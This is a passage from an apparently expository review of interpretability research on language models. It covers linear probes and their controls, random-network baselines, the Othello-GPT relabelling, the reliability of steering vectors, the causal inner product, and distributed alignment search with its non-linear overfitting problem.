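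It helps to use a control that tests for the probe's most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments still beat this control.

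The shortcut may also lie in the input. The brightness of a photo is an average of its pixel values, so a linear probe can read it from the raw pixels, and reading it from a layer of a network is little evidence of what the network has learned. For text, researchers can train a classifier on surface properties, as the study of learners' essays did with essay length and average sentence and word length. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. The probe's score matters only to the extent that it exceeds that classifier's score.

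If a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds on the same activations, the activations contain the information in a form that a single inner product can't recover. If both do equally well, the linear probe recovers most of what the MLP can. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), MLP probes for attributes of photos improved on linear ones by only 0.01 to 0.03. Any gap needs its own control, because an MLP can also fit random targets. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on, an MLP reached 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, but the MLP also reached 93.0% on a control task whose targets followed randomly assigned rules.

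### Othello and the wrong feature

The best-known failure of a linear probe involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The network learned to continue a game with legal moves, although its training data included no description of the board. Li and colleagues then tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear probes did badly, which suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

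Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They trained linear probes on 3.5 million game sequences. The table shows the range of accuracies across the network's eight layers on 1,000 held-out games.

| Method | Accuracy |
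|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 33.9–37.0% |
| Always guessing the most likely state of the square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear probe: black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The choice of baseline matters here too. The linear probe for black and white looks successful when compared with an untrained network. But in the first layer it does little better than guessing the most likely state, and in later layers it does only moderately better. On a half-full board, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would also be right 75% of the time.

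The labels matter because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe that combines m and t gives a reading of αm + βt + c. The readings for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the readings for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So the black readings can't both lie above a threshold while the white readings both lie below it. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying m and t.

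A linear probe's accuracy depends on the inputs as well as the labels. If the dataset had contained only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same feature, and the original linear probe would have done as well as the new one.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature, so it is weak evidence that a network has no linear representation of the subject, in this case the board. The failure that Li and colleagues found does show that disc colour isn't linearly readable across all positions. But being free to change the labels also creates a risk, because someone who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that passes by luck. This is not a serious worry for Othello, because the new definition is simple, works for all squares and reaches 99% on unseen games, and adding the probe's directions to the activations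 changes the network's moves as predicted. The risk is greater for a vaguer concept, such as honesty, which can be defined in many more ways.

### Significance tests

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) turned the linear representation hypothesis into a statistical hypothesis in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 sentences labelled with 47 concepts, such as "location" or "genre", in 90 combinations. First they looked for weighted sums of the concept labels that correlate strongly with weighted sums of the entries of the activation vectors. Then they tested whether the vector for a combination is the sum of vectors for its concepts, which is a stronger property than linear readability. They averaged the activation vectors for each combination, left one combination out, and estimated a vector for every concept from the rest. They then added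 the estimated vectors for the concepts in the missing combination to predict its average.

As a control, they shuffled the labels across sentences and repeated the analysis 100 times. For SBERT, a model that produces one vector per sentence, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the true vectors, compared with 0.49 after shuffling. The right combination was among the five nearest in 59% of cases, compared with 4% after shuffling. Both differences were significant (p < 0.01).

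In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) present a theorem that a classifier with the lowest possible loss recovers the hidden variables that generated its data, up to a linear transformation. The theorem assumes that these variables lie on a sphere, scattered around one centre per class, and that different values always produce different inputs, along with some further assumptions. The hidden variables are unknown for real photos, so they used human annotations instead, such as an object's size or position, and found that linear probes on two image classifiers predicted these better than chance.

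These results reject the hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to the labels, but they are far from showing that the representation is linear. A probe that is right on 51.5% of 10,000 balanced test examples is three standard errors above chance but useless for reading the feature. Guo and colleagues' own results on word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, are a milder example. When they predicted a word's vector from its root and suffixes, the cosine similarity was higher than in every shuffled run but only 0.44, so most of the vector remained unexplained.

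To support a claim that a feature is readable within a tolerance, a researcher should test the opposite null hypothesis, that the error rate is at or above the tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 5%, a probe that makes 450 mistakes on 10,000 independent test examples is about 2.3 standard errors below the limit of 500. The researcher can then reject the null hypothesis. This shows only that the feature is readable for these inputs. In the code with nine neurons for coloured shapes, the probe for "red" makes no errors even though colour and shape don't add.

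Lee and colleagues raise the further problem that a null hypothesis has to specify what activations would look like without linear structure. Nobody knows this in general, so researchers choose something convenient, such as shuffled labels or a Gaussian distribution, and rejecting it may reflect that choice more than the network. Guo and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer for text, before any training. The cosine similarity was 0.9884 with the real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so the high score was uninformative. But the right combination was among the five nearest in 44% of cases, the same as after a million training steps.

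### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found statistically significant activity in regions of the salmon's brain during the task. The analysis tested so many regions that some would pass by chance, and it did not correct for this.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. Many of its methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, return plausible results for networks with random weights. They recommend that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against networks that lack the mechanism in question. For a probe, the test works as follows. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.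 Then replace the weights with random ones B times, train a new probe each time, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks with at least the same accuracy) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

They tried this on three features. The first was the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of random networks. The second was parts of speech in BERT, where only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The third was the location of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained token vectors, and only the layers above them were random. A probe on the token vectors alone already had an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the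 last random layer but rose slightly across the trained layers. The difference was highly significant in the final layers.

Probes do well on random networks because these networks preserve information about their input. A review containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", even with random weights, and the probe can learn which words matter. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason, which is that almost any smooth function of the input can be written as a weighted sum of the outputs of a wide enough layer of random non-linear functions. In the paper's simulation, the input depended on two hidden numbers, and about 100 random units were enough for a linear probe to recover both almost perfectly.

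These results don't refute claims of linear readability. If a probe can read sentiment from a random network, sentiment is linearly readable there. The comparison tests whether training made the feature more readable, which is usually what people want to know when they say that a model "has learned to represent" something. Méloux and colleagues say that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may well contain the information. A network with random layers on top of trained token vectors tests what the later layers add, while one with entirely random weights tests the effect of training as a whole. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activation vectors at random, but this can't help with an ordinary linear probe, because a new probe trained on the rotated vectors can rotate its weights to match and reach the same accuracy.

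Beating the random networks still leaves what Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. If all the French texts in a dataset are about wine, a probe for French and a probe for wine have the same accuracy. Comparisons with random networks can't distinguish the two, but different data might. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature, although the two are related. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is more reliable when examples with and without the target behaviour are better separated along the steering direction.

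Kutluozen and colleagues propose stricter tests. One reverses the probe, predicting the activation vector from the features. In their simulation with 1,024 units, this reverse R² was about 0.2 for a random network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights, though ordinary linear probes did not distinguish the three. The other tests check whether the features account for the directions in which the activations vary most, and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. Pretrained vision models scored better than random networks but well below the ideal.

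Passing the reverse test requires much more than readability. If a layer is an exact sum of 1,000 independent features of equal strength, each feature explains only 0.1% of the variance. We should therefore expect a low score for a single feature in a large language model, even if f(x) = Az(x) holds perfectly.

### Which facts become linearly readable

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked in the training data for the reason why the relation between country and capital is linear in some models and the one between company and CEO is not. They used a set of factual relations, each with many pairs of a subject and an object, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet". For each relation they approximated the model's computation with

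o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's activation vector at a middle layer, and o is the final activation vector, from which the model predicts the object. W contains the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples, which measure how much each entry of o changes with a small change in each entry of s. The number β corrects the scale. Unlike an ordinary probe, W isn't fitted to labels, so memorisation is less of a concern.

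Their main score is the share of cases in which an edit based on this map changes the model's answer as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar", so it measures more than readability. Across relations, the score correlated strongly with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training.

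A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without representing that relation linearly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map scored 44%. The stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. The model must be producing these answers in some way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

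The pattern extends beyond one model. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo's scores and used it to estimate how often the objects occur in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's probabilities for the answers. But this evidence is all correlational. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, and three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. Researchers could test for causation more directly by training models on data in which they have changed the frequencies.

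### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear representations. In the paper's simplified model of language, every token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

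Their first argument builds on the formula for the last layer, in which ⟨h(x), u(queen) − u(king)⟩ is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, these odds are the same as the odds of "woman" against "man". Then

⟨h(x), [u(queen) − u(king)] − [u(woman) − u(man)]⟩ = 0

for all these contexts. The two differences can therefore only disagree in directions that are perpendicular to all of these vectors h(x). Apart from that, they are the same.

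Equal odds are a strong assumption, since real contexts rarely give two word pairs the same odds. The second argument drops this assumption and considers contexts that fix the concept. The wrong token then has a probability of zero, which a model can only approach by making the inner products ever larger. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of this part of training, that as the differences for all word pairs grow, gradient descent turns them towards the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence was more similar to the difference between French and Spanish words than to the differences for most other concepts, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

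Like the derivation by Park and colleagues, both arguments apply only to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that experiments mostly show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best there. A study of hallucination, sycophancy and four other behaviours found the best results at layer 15 of 28. Probe accuracy for time and place stops improving about halfway through the network.

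Some of the apparent decline in the last layers may depend on the measure. In Guo and colleagues' test, the cosine similarity for SBERT fell from 0.94 in the second-to-last layer to 0.78 in the last, which they describe as a drop in compositionality. But with shuffled labels it fell more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the margin over this control was larger in the last layer. The share of correct combinations among the five nearest hardly changed (62% and 59%).

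The theory and the experiments mostly concern different features, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues' concepts distinguish one possible next token from another. The political slant of a text often makes little difference to the next word, so it may not need to stay easily readable in the last layers. This would explain why linear readability declines there, but not why it arises in the middle layers. Elhage and colleagues argue that a linear format is convenient for the next layer. Their argument applies at any depth, but it doesn't prove that training produces such a format, and Lee and colleagues list the question as an open problem.

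## Does the network use the direction, and do adding and scaling work as predicted?

A probe can recover a feature that no later layer uses. Layers only add to the residual stream, so information about the input tends to stay in it, whether or not later layers use it. A probe may also recover a feature only because that feature occurs together with one the model uses, as when all the French texts in a dataset are about wine.

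To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers intervene on the activations. They can remove a direction, add one, or copy part of the activation vector from another input.

### Removing a direction

Suppose a feature has the representation vector a and the probe vector b, scaled so that ⟨b, a⟩ = 1. To set the feature's value to zero, a researcher replaces the activation vector h with

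h′ = h − ⟨b, h⟩a

In the earlier example, a text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 had the activation vector (5, 3). The formula subtracts 2 × (1, 0) and leaves (3, 3), which has a cat reading of 0 and a happy reading of 3, as intended.

Researchers often use one vector v of length 1 for both jobs and compute h − ⟨v, h⟩v. If v points along the cat probe, the result is (4, 4), so the cat reading is 0 but the happy reading rises to 4. If v points along the cat representation, the result is (0, 3), and the cat reading is −3. Both procedures can be described as "removing the cat direction", but neither changes h in the way that removing only the cats from the text would.

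Zero isn't always a neutral value either. Setting latitude to zero, for example, puts every city on the equator, so for such features it makes more sense to substitute the average value.

If the model uses the cat feature, removing it should change the answers to questions about cats and leave most other answers alone. If the answers about cats stay the same, the model doesn't depend on this representation at this layer. It may have a copy of the information at another token position, or later layers may compute it again. If removing a random direction of similar importance does as much damage, a change in the answers isn't enough to support the claim that the model uses the cat feature.

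### Adding a direction

Adding αa to the activations allows more detailed predictions. The output should shift towards the feature, a larger α should shift it further, and the effect should be similar in different texts. Adding two vectors at once should produce both effects. At least one of these predictions fails if adding a vector has no effect, shifts the output away from the feature on many inputs, or changes something unrelated.

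In the last layer, some of this follows from the architecture. Apart from the effect of normalisation, adding αa changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

α⟨a, u(queen) − u(king)⟩

where u(y) is the output vector for the token y. Doubling α doubles the change, whatever the model has learned. In earlier layers the added vector still has to pass through attention and MLPs, which need not respond in proportion to its size, so experiments there are more informative.

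*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares 24 families of yes-or-no concepts. On Llama-8B, steering for a continent raised the target probability by up to 0.77, while steering for concepts related to parity (odd or even) typically changed it by less than 0.01. According to the paper, a steering vector works to the extent that it aligns with the output step. A score for this alignment correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87. Concepts with low scores could still be present in the activations in a form that a non-linear probe recovered. The failure to steer parity is therefore evidence against additive use of the tested vectors, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of parity.

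Testing only whether a vector shifts a model towards the target behaviour can miss damage to its other behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé therefore propose separate checks for fluency and unrelated abilities, and for behaviour closely related to the target. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, for example, might also make it refuse harmless ones on similar topics.

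Steering can work well when its strength depends on the input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the maths performance of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed some of its MLP weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit is a form of steering. It adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the activations, and the multiple depends linearly on the current activations. Astra had built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model tended to get stuck in loops. Training a separate "sensing vector" to set the strength improved the results further. The edit resembles the formula for removal, with one vector to measure the activations and another to change them.

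### Why steering works on some inputs and backfires on others

Most steering vectors add the same amount to every input. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested such vectors on 40 datasets and found that several vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. A vector can do this and still have the intended effect on average over a dataset.

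Braun looked for the cause in 36 datasets, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each dataset has 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which matches a certain behaviour. In a question about short-sightedness, for instance, the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun gave the model each question once with the matching answer yᵢ⁺ filled in and once with the other answer yᵢ⁻, and recorded the activation vectors at the answer token in layer 13 of 32. The steering vector is the average difference,

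s = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

with N = 250. Braun then added s while the model answered 500 new questions. The effect on each question is the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. If it is negative, the vector has pushed the model the wrong way.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well this worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between s and the individual differences. For example, suppose each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular, question-specific part of length 3. If the question-specific parts average to zero, s equals the shared part, and its cosine similarity with each difference is only 1/√10, or about 0.32.

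The other property is how well the two kinds of answer separate along s. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the activations' positions along s. If the means are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 on each side gives d′ = 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1. With bell-shaped distributions, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 2% of examples in the first case and 31% in the second.

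Across the 36 datasets, both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions on which it backfired. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failures, because for most datasets a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The averaged vector was stable even where the individual differences disagreed.

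Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of training prompt, such as prompts with explicit instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. This is possible because two vectors have the same effect if they differ only by a component that has no effect on later layers. For example, if a neuron has weights (0, 1), adding (0, 1) or (1, 1) to its input changes its output by the same amount. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the unique direction for a feature.

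Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often non-linear. The correlations are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that even if a concept is represented linearly, a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other features that happened to occur with the concept. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the possibility that a concept's representation changes with the context, and learns an intervention that adapts to the context.

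The datasets may also cause some of the unreliability. According to Braun, the 2024 study found that steerability varied similarly across datasets for Llama 2 and Qwen, and that part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". If a dataset about short-sightedness mixes impatience, distrust and a dislike of waiting, the differences between its answers will point in different directions even if the model represents each of these linearly. A researcher could group questions with similar differences and test a separate vector on each group. If the separate vectors worked, that would show that one vector was too few. Whether the dataset contained several features or one feature that changes direction would then depend partly on how the researcher defines the feature.

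### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, more directly challenges the predictions about adding and scaling. Earlier counterexamples came from circular features, which linear probes can still read, or from networks quite unlike today's language models. Hewitt wanted counterexamples that involved common steering goals in ordinary language models.

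In the first experiment, Hewitt searched for one vector v and four numbers α₁ to α₄ such that adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and none of the other three. One task was to respond with negative sentiment, as judged by a language model, to requests such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Gradient descent found such a vector, so the same direction steered the model towards four different tasks at four different sizes. If the size of a vector expressed the intensity of one feature, adding a larger multiple of v should have produced more of the same behaviour.

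The second experiment tested addition. Hewitt found two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that steer for different tasks, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their features, the sum should have steered for both original tasks.

Hewitt trained the vectors to make the desired responses more likely, with a KL penalty, which usually limits how far the output probabilities move from those of the unmodified model. One could object that the vectors are unnatural, because a search that can adjust thousands of numbers may find a vector that no text would produce. Such a vector may be poor evidence about the features that the model learned.

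Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to consider the usual vectors more natural. Averages of activations in a high-dimensional space and vectors from sparse autoencoders are odd objects too. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some precise definition of naturalness may exclude the counterexamples, and invites critics to propose one and show that it does.

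The point about quality only partly answers the objection. A vector can steer well because of how later layers respond to it, even if it doesn't match anything the model produces in its own activations. αv could be called natural if some pairs of ordinary texts produce activations that differ by about αv. Researchers could check this for each of the four sizes. They could also compute difference-of-means vectors for many tasks, without optimising them for strange behaviour, and measure how often rescaling a vector or adding vectors together makes the model perform an unrelated task.

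Features that add and scale perfectly could also produce both results. Suppose a model chose among behaviours by comparing scores, as it does with tokens, and each score changed in proportion to the size α of the added vector. The scores for four tasks might be α − 1, 2α − 4, 3α − 9 and 4α − 16, with 0 for an ordinary response.

| Size α | Ordinary | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Highest score |
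|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 | Ordinary |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −8 | Task 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Task 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Task 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | Task 4 |

If all scores were ten times as large, the highest one would win almost every time. Adding two vectors can also change the result. If v₁ adds 3 to the score of task 1 and 2 to that of task 3, and v₂ adds 3 to task 2 and 2 to task 3, their sum adds 3, 3 and 4 to the scores of tasks 1, 2 and 3, so task 3 wins. In this example, v₁ steers toward task 1 even though it is a mixture of two features.

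This doesn't show that the models in Hewitt's experiments work this way, and Hewitt interprets the results as evidence of highly non-linear processing. Plotting each task's score against α would help decide between the two explanations. If the linear explanation is right, every score follows a straight line, whereas non-linear processing could make task 1's score rise and then fall.

On either account, the experiments refute the assumption that every vector that steers for a task represents a single feature and keeps its meaning when rescaled or added to another vector. As Hewitt acknowledges, some features may still have such vectors. Every feature could even have one, since finding vectors that lack this property doesn't rule out others that have it. The experiments also don't measure how the model combines features when it processes ordinary text, which is what f(x) = Az(x) describes.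 Still, someone who uses steering vectors can't assume that a vector tested at one strength will work the same way at another, or that two vectors that work separately will work together.

### The causal inner product

Reading and steering may need different vectors, so a rule for converting one into the other would be useful. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is such a rule for the last layer. It replaces the ordinary inner product of two vectors x and y with xᵀMy, where the matrix M weights some directions more than others.

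In the example with cats and happiness, the right matrix is

M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The matrix M turns probe vectors into steering vectors. It maps the cat probe (1, −1) to the cat representation (1, 0), and the happy probe (0, 1) to the happy representation (1, 1). M also defines the new inner product, under which the two concepts are perpendicular. The probes have an ordinary inner product of −1, but b_catᵀMb_happy = 0.

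In a real model, nobody knows the representation vectors from which to work out M. Park and colleagues start with causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely without each other. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that such concepts vary independently across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and choose

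M = Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors u(y). If b is the probe vector u(queen) − u(king), the steering vector for gender is Σ⁻¹b, up to its length. As Lee and colleagues describe it, this choice unites the subspace, measurement and intervention versions of the hypothesis. Park and colleagues also found that the vectors for many separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular under this inner product.

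Golechha and Nandi (2024) object that this is weak evidence, because random concepts are also nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The choice of M can add to the effect. Setting M to Σ⁻¹ is the same as multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) before taking ordinary inner products. This multiplication, called whitening, gives the output vectors the same variance in every direction, and so shrinks any large component they share. Lee and colleagues cite another result by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even if the concepts aren't causally separable.

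Lee and colleagues see a similar problem in a later test of hierarchical concepts. That test found that the vector v_mammal − v_animal was almost perpendicular to v_animal, unlike in a comparison with random vectors. But a random vector r is nearly perpendicular to v_mammal, so

⟨v_mammal − r, r⟩ ≈ −‖r‖²

If both vectors have the same length, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.71. The random comparison was bound to give a clearly non-zero value, so the contrast with it isn't informative.

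These objections concern whether near-perpendicular vectors show that the theory describes the model, not whether the algebra is correct. A better test would apply the same whitening to separable concepts and to concepts that depend on each other, then check whether only the separable ones are perpendicular. Another would steer the model with Σ⁻¹b and with b, and compare the effects on the target concept and on other concepts.

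The picture also can't be exact for a layer with more features than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a plane, where intervening on one affects the others because they can't all be perpendicular under any inner product.

### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Researchers who add a steering vector have to choose its size. A swap avoids this choice by taking the feature's value from another input. It also tests the more specific hypothesis that the network follows a certain algorithm and stores one of its intermediate results in a certain subspace.

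*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four short vectors, x₁ to x₄. The network has to output whether "x₁ equals x₂" has the same truth value as "x₃ equals x₄". One possible algorithm first stores whether x₁ equals x₂, then compares that result with whether x₃ equals x₄. On a base input where x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, the algorithm's answer is yes. Replacing its stored result with the one from a source input where x₁ and x₂ differ changes the answer to no. If the network follows this algorithm, copying the part of its activations that stores this result should change its answer too.

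Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for that part. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number k of dimensions that the stored result may occupy.
2. Multiply the activation vectors of the base and source inputs by a matrix W that preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace k entries of the transformed base vector with the corresponding entries of the transformed source vector.
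4. Undo the transformation and let the network finish its computation.

If R contains the k rows of W that belong to the swapped entries, the new activation vector is

h′ = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying by RᵀR keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. When k = 1, R has a single row r, and the formula adds ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩r, a steering vector whose size depends on the two inputs.

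The network's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts W to minimise

L = −Σ log p(y | x_base, swap)

where y is the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's.

If the network solves the task but this accuracy is no better than guessing, that is evidence against the claim that k dimensions of this layer hold the intermediate result in linear form. The evidence is indirect, because the search may have missed a suitable subspace or the result may be in another layer. In the equality task, linear maps did well in the early layers of a small network, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer.

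High accuracy can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues mention the risk of what Makelov and colleagues (2024) call interpretability illusions. Suppose an activation vector is (p, q), where p is 1 or −1 depending on a feature and q is always 0 on real inputs. Later layers ignore p and respond only to q. Swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 from a source with p = 1 into a base with p = −1 gives (0, 1), so q becomes 1 and the output changes. With the values of p reversed, q becomes −1. The output follows the source perfectly, even though the unmodified network never uses the feature. A researcher could notice the problem by checking whether the swapped vectors resemble activations on real inputs.

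### What happens without the restriction to linear maps

DAS normally assumes that the feature occupies a linear subspace. If features can be non-linear, it seems natural to replace W with any reversible function φ, swap entries of φ(h) and apply the inverse of φ. Sutter and colleagues prove that the test then loses its content. Under certain assumptions, a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. They assume that:

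- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs give different activation vectors in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output;
- the order of steps in the algorithm fits the order of layers in the network;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an activation vector contains complete information about its input, so φ can in principle identify that input. A swap then combines entries from two inputs, and the inverse of φ can map the combination to any vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network appears to follow the algorithm because φ and its inverse were chosen to produce the required answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

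The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so they tested this with reversible neural networks of different sizes instead of a matrix. In the equality task, these brought the accuracy in the third layer close to 100%, which removed the apparent difference between layers. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

They repeated the test with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that order to choose the final name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including those that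 hadn't learned the task, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. Interchange accuracy therefore can't show by itself that a network follows an algorithm.

Control tasks exposed the same problem in probes, and the remedies are similar. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its low accuracy revealed the overfitting.

Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model got better at the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that this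 pattern supports linear representations, but say that they can't justify this formally. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think that the features are linear. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

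## Which features need more than one dimension, or are not linear at all?

The choice between linear and non-linear maps would be easier if we knew which features have a linear representation. Several features in trained networks don't fit along a single direction, but they depart from linearity to different degrees:

- A feature may need several numbers instead of one. If it contributes a fixed matrix times those numbers, it fills a plane or a larger subspace and is still linear there.
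- The feature's values may lie on a curve inside such a subspace, as the days of the week can lie on a circle. The straight line between two days then passes through points that represent no day.
- The length of a vector, not its direction, may determine what it means. In that case no subspace belongs to the feature.

### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features without choosing them in advance. They expected a sparse autoencoder to approximate a circle with many dictionary vectors, not two. Two vectors that span the plane would both have to be active for most points, and the sparsity penalty favours a single vector close to each point. Neighbouring vectors around the circle have a high cosine similarity, which makes them easy to group. The search has four steps:

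1. Link any two dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster.
2. Run the autoencoder on real activations and keep only what one cluster contributes, ignoring inputs on which the cluster is inactive.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Project the points onto the plane of components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, up to 4 and 5.
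4. Compute two scores in each plane and average them.

The first score, the separability index, is their mutual-information measure of dependence. It is zero for two independent features and high for a circle. The second is the mixture index,

M = max P( |⟨v, f⟩ + c| < ε √E[(⟨v, f⟩ + c)²] )

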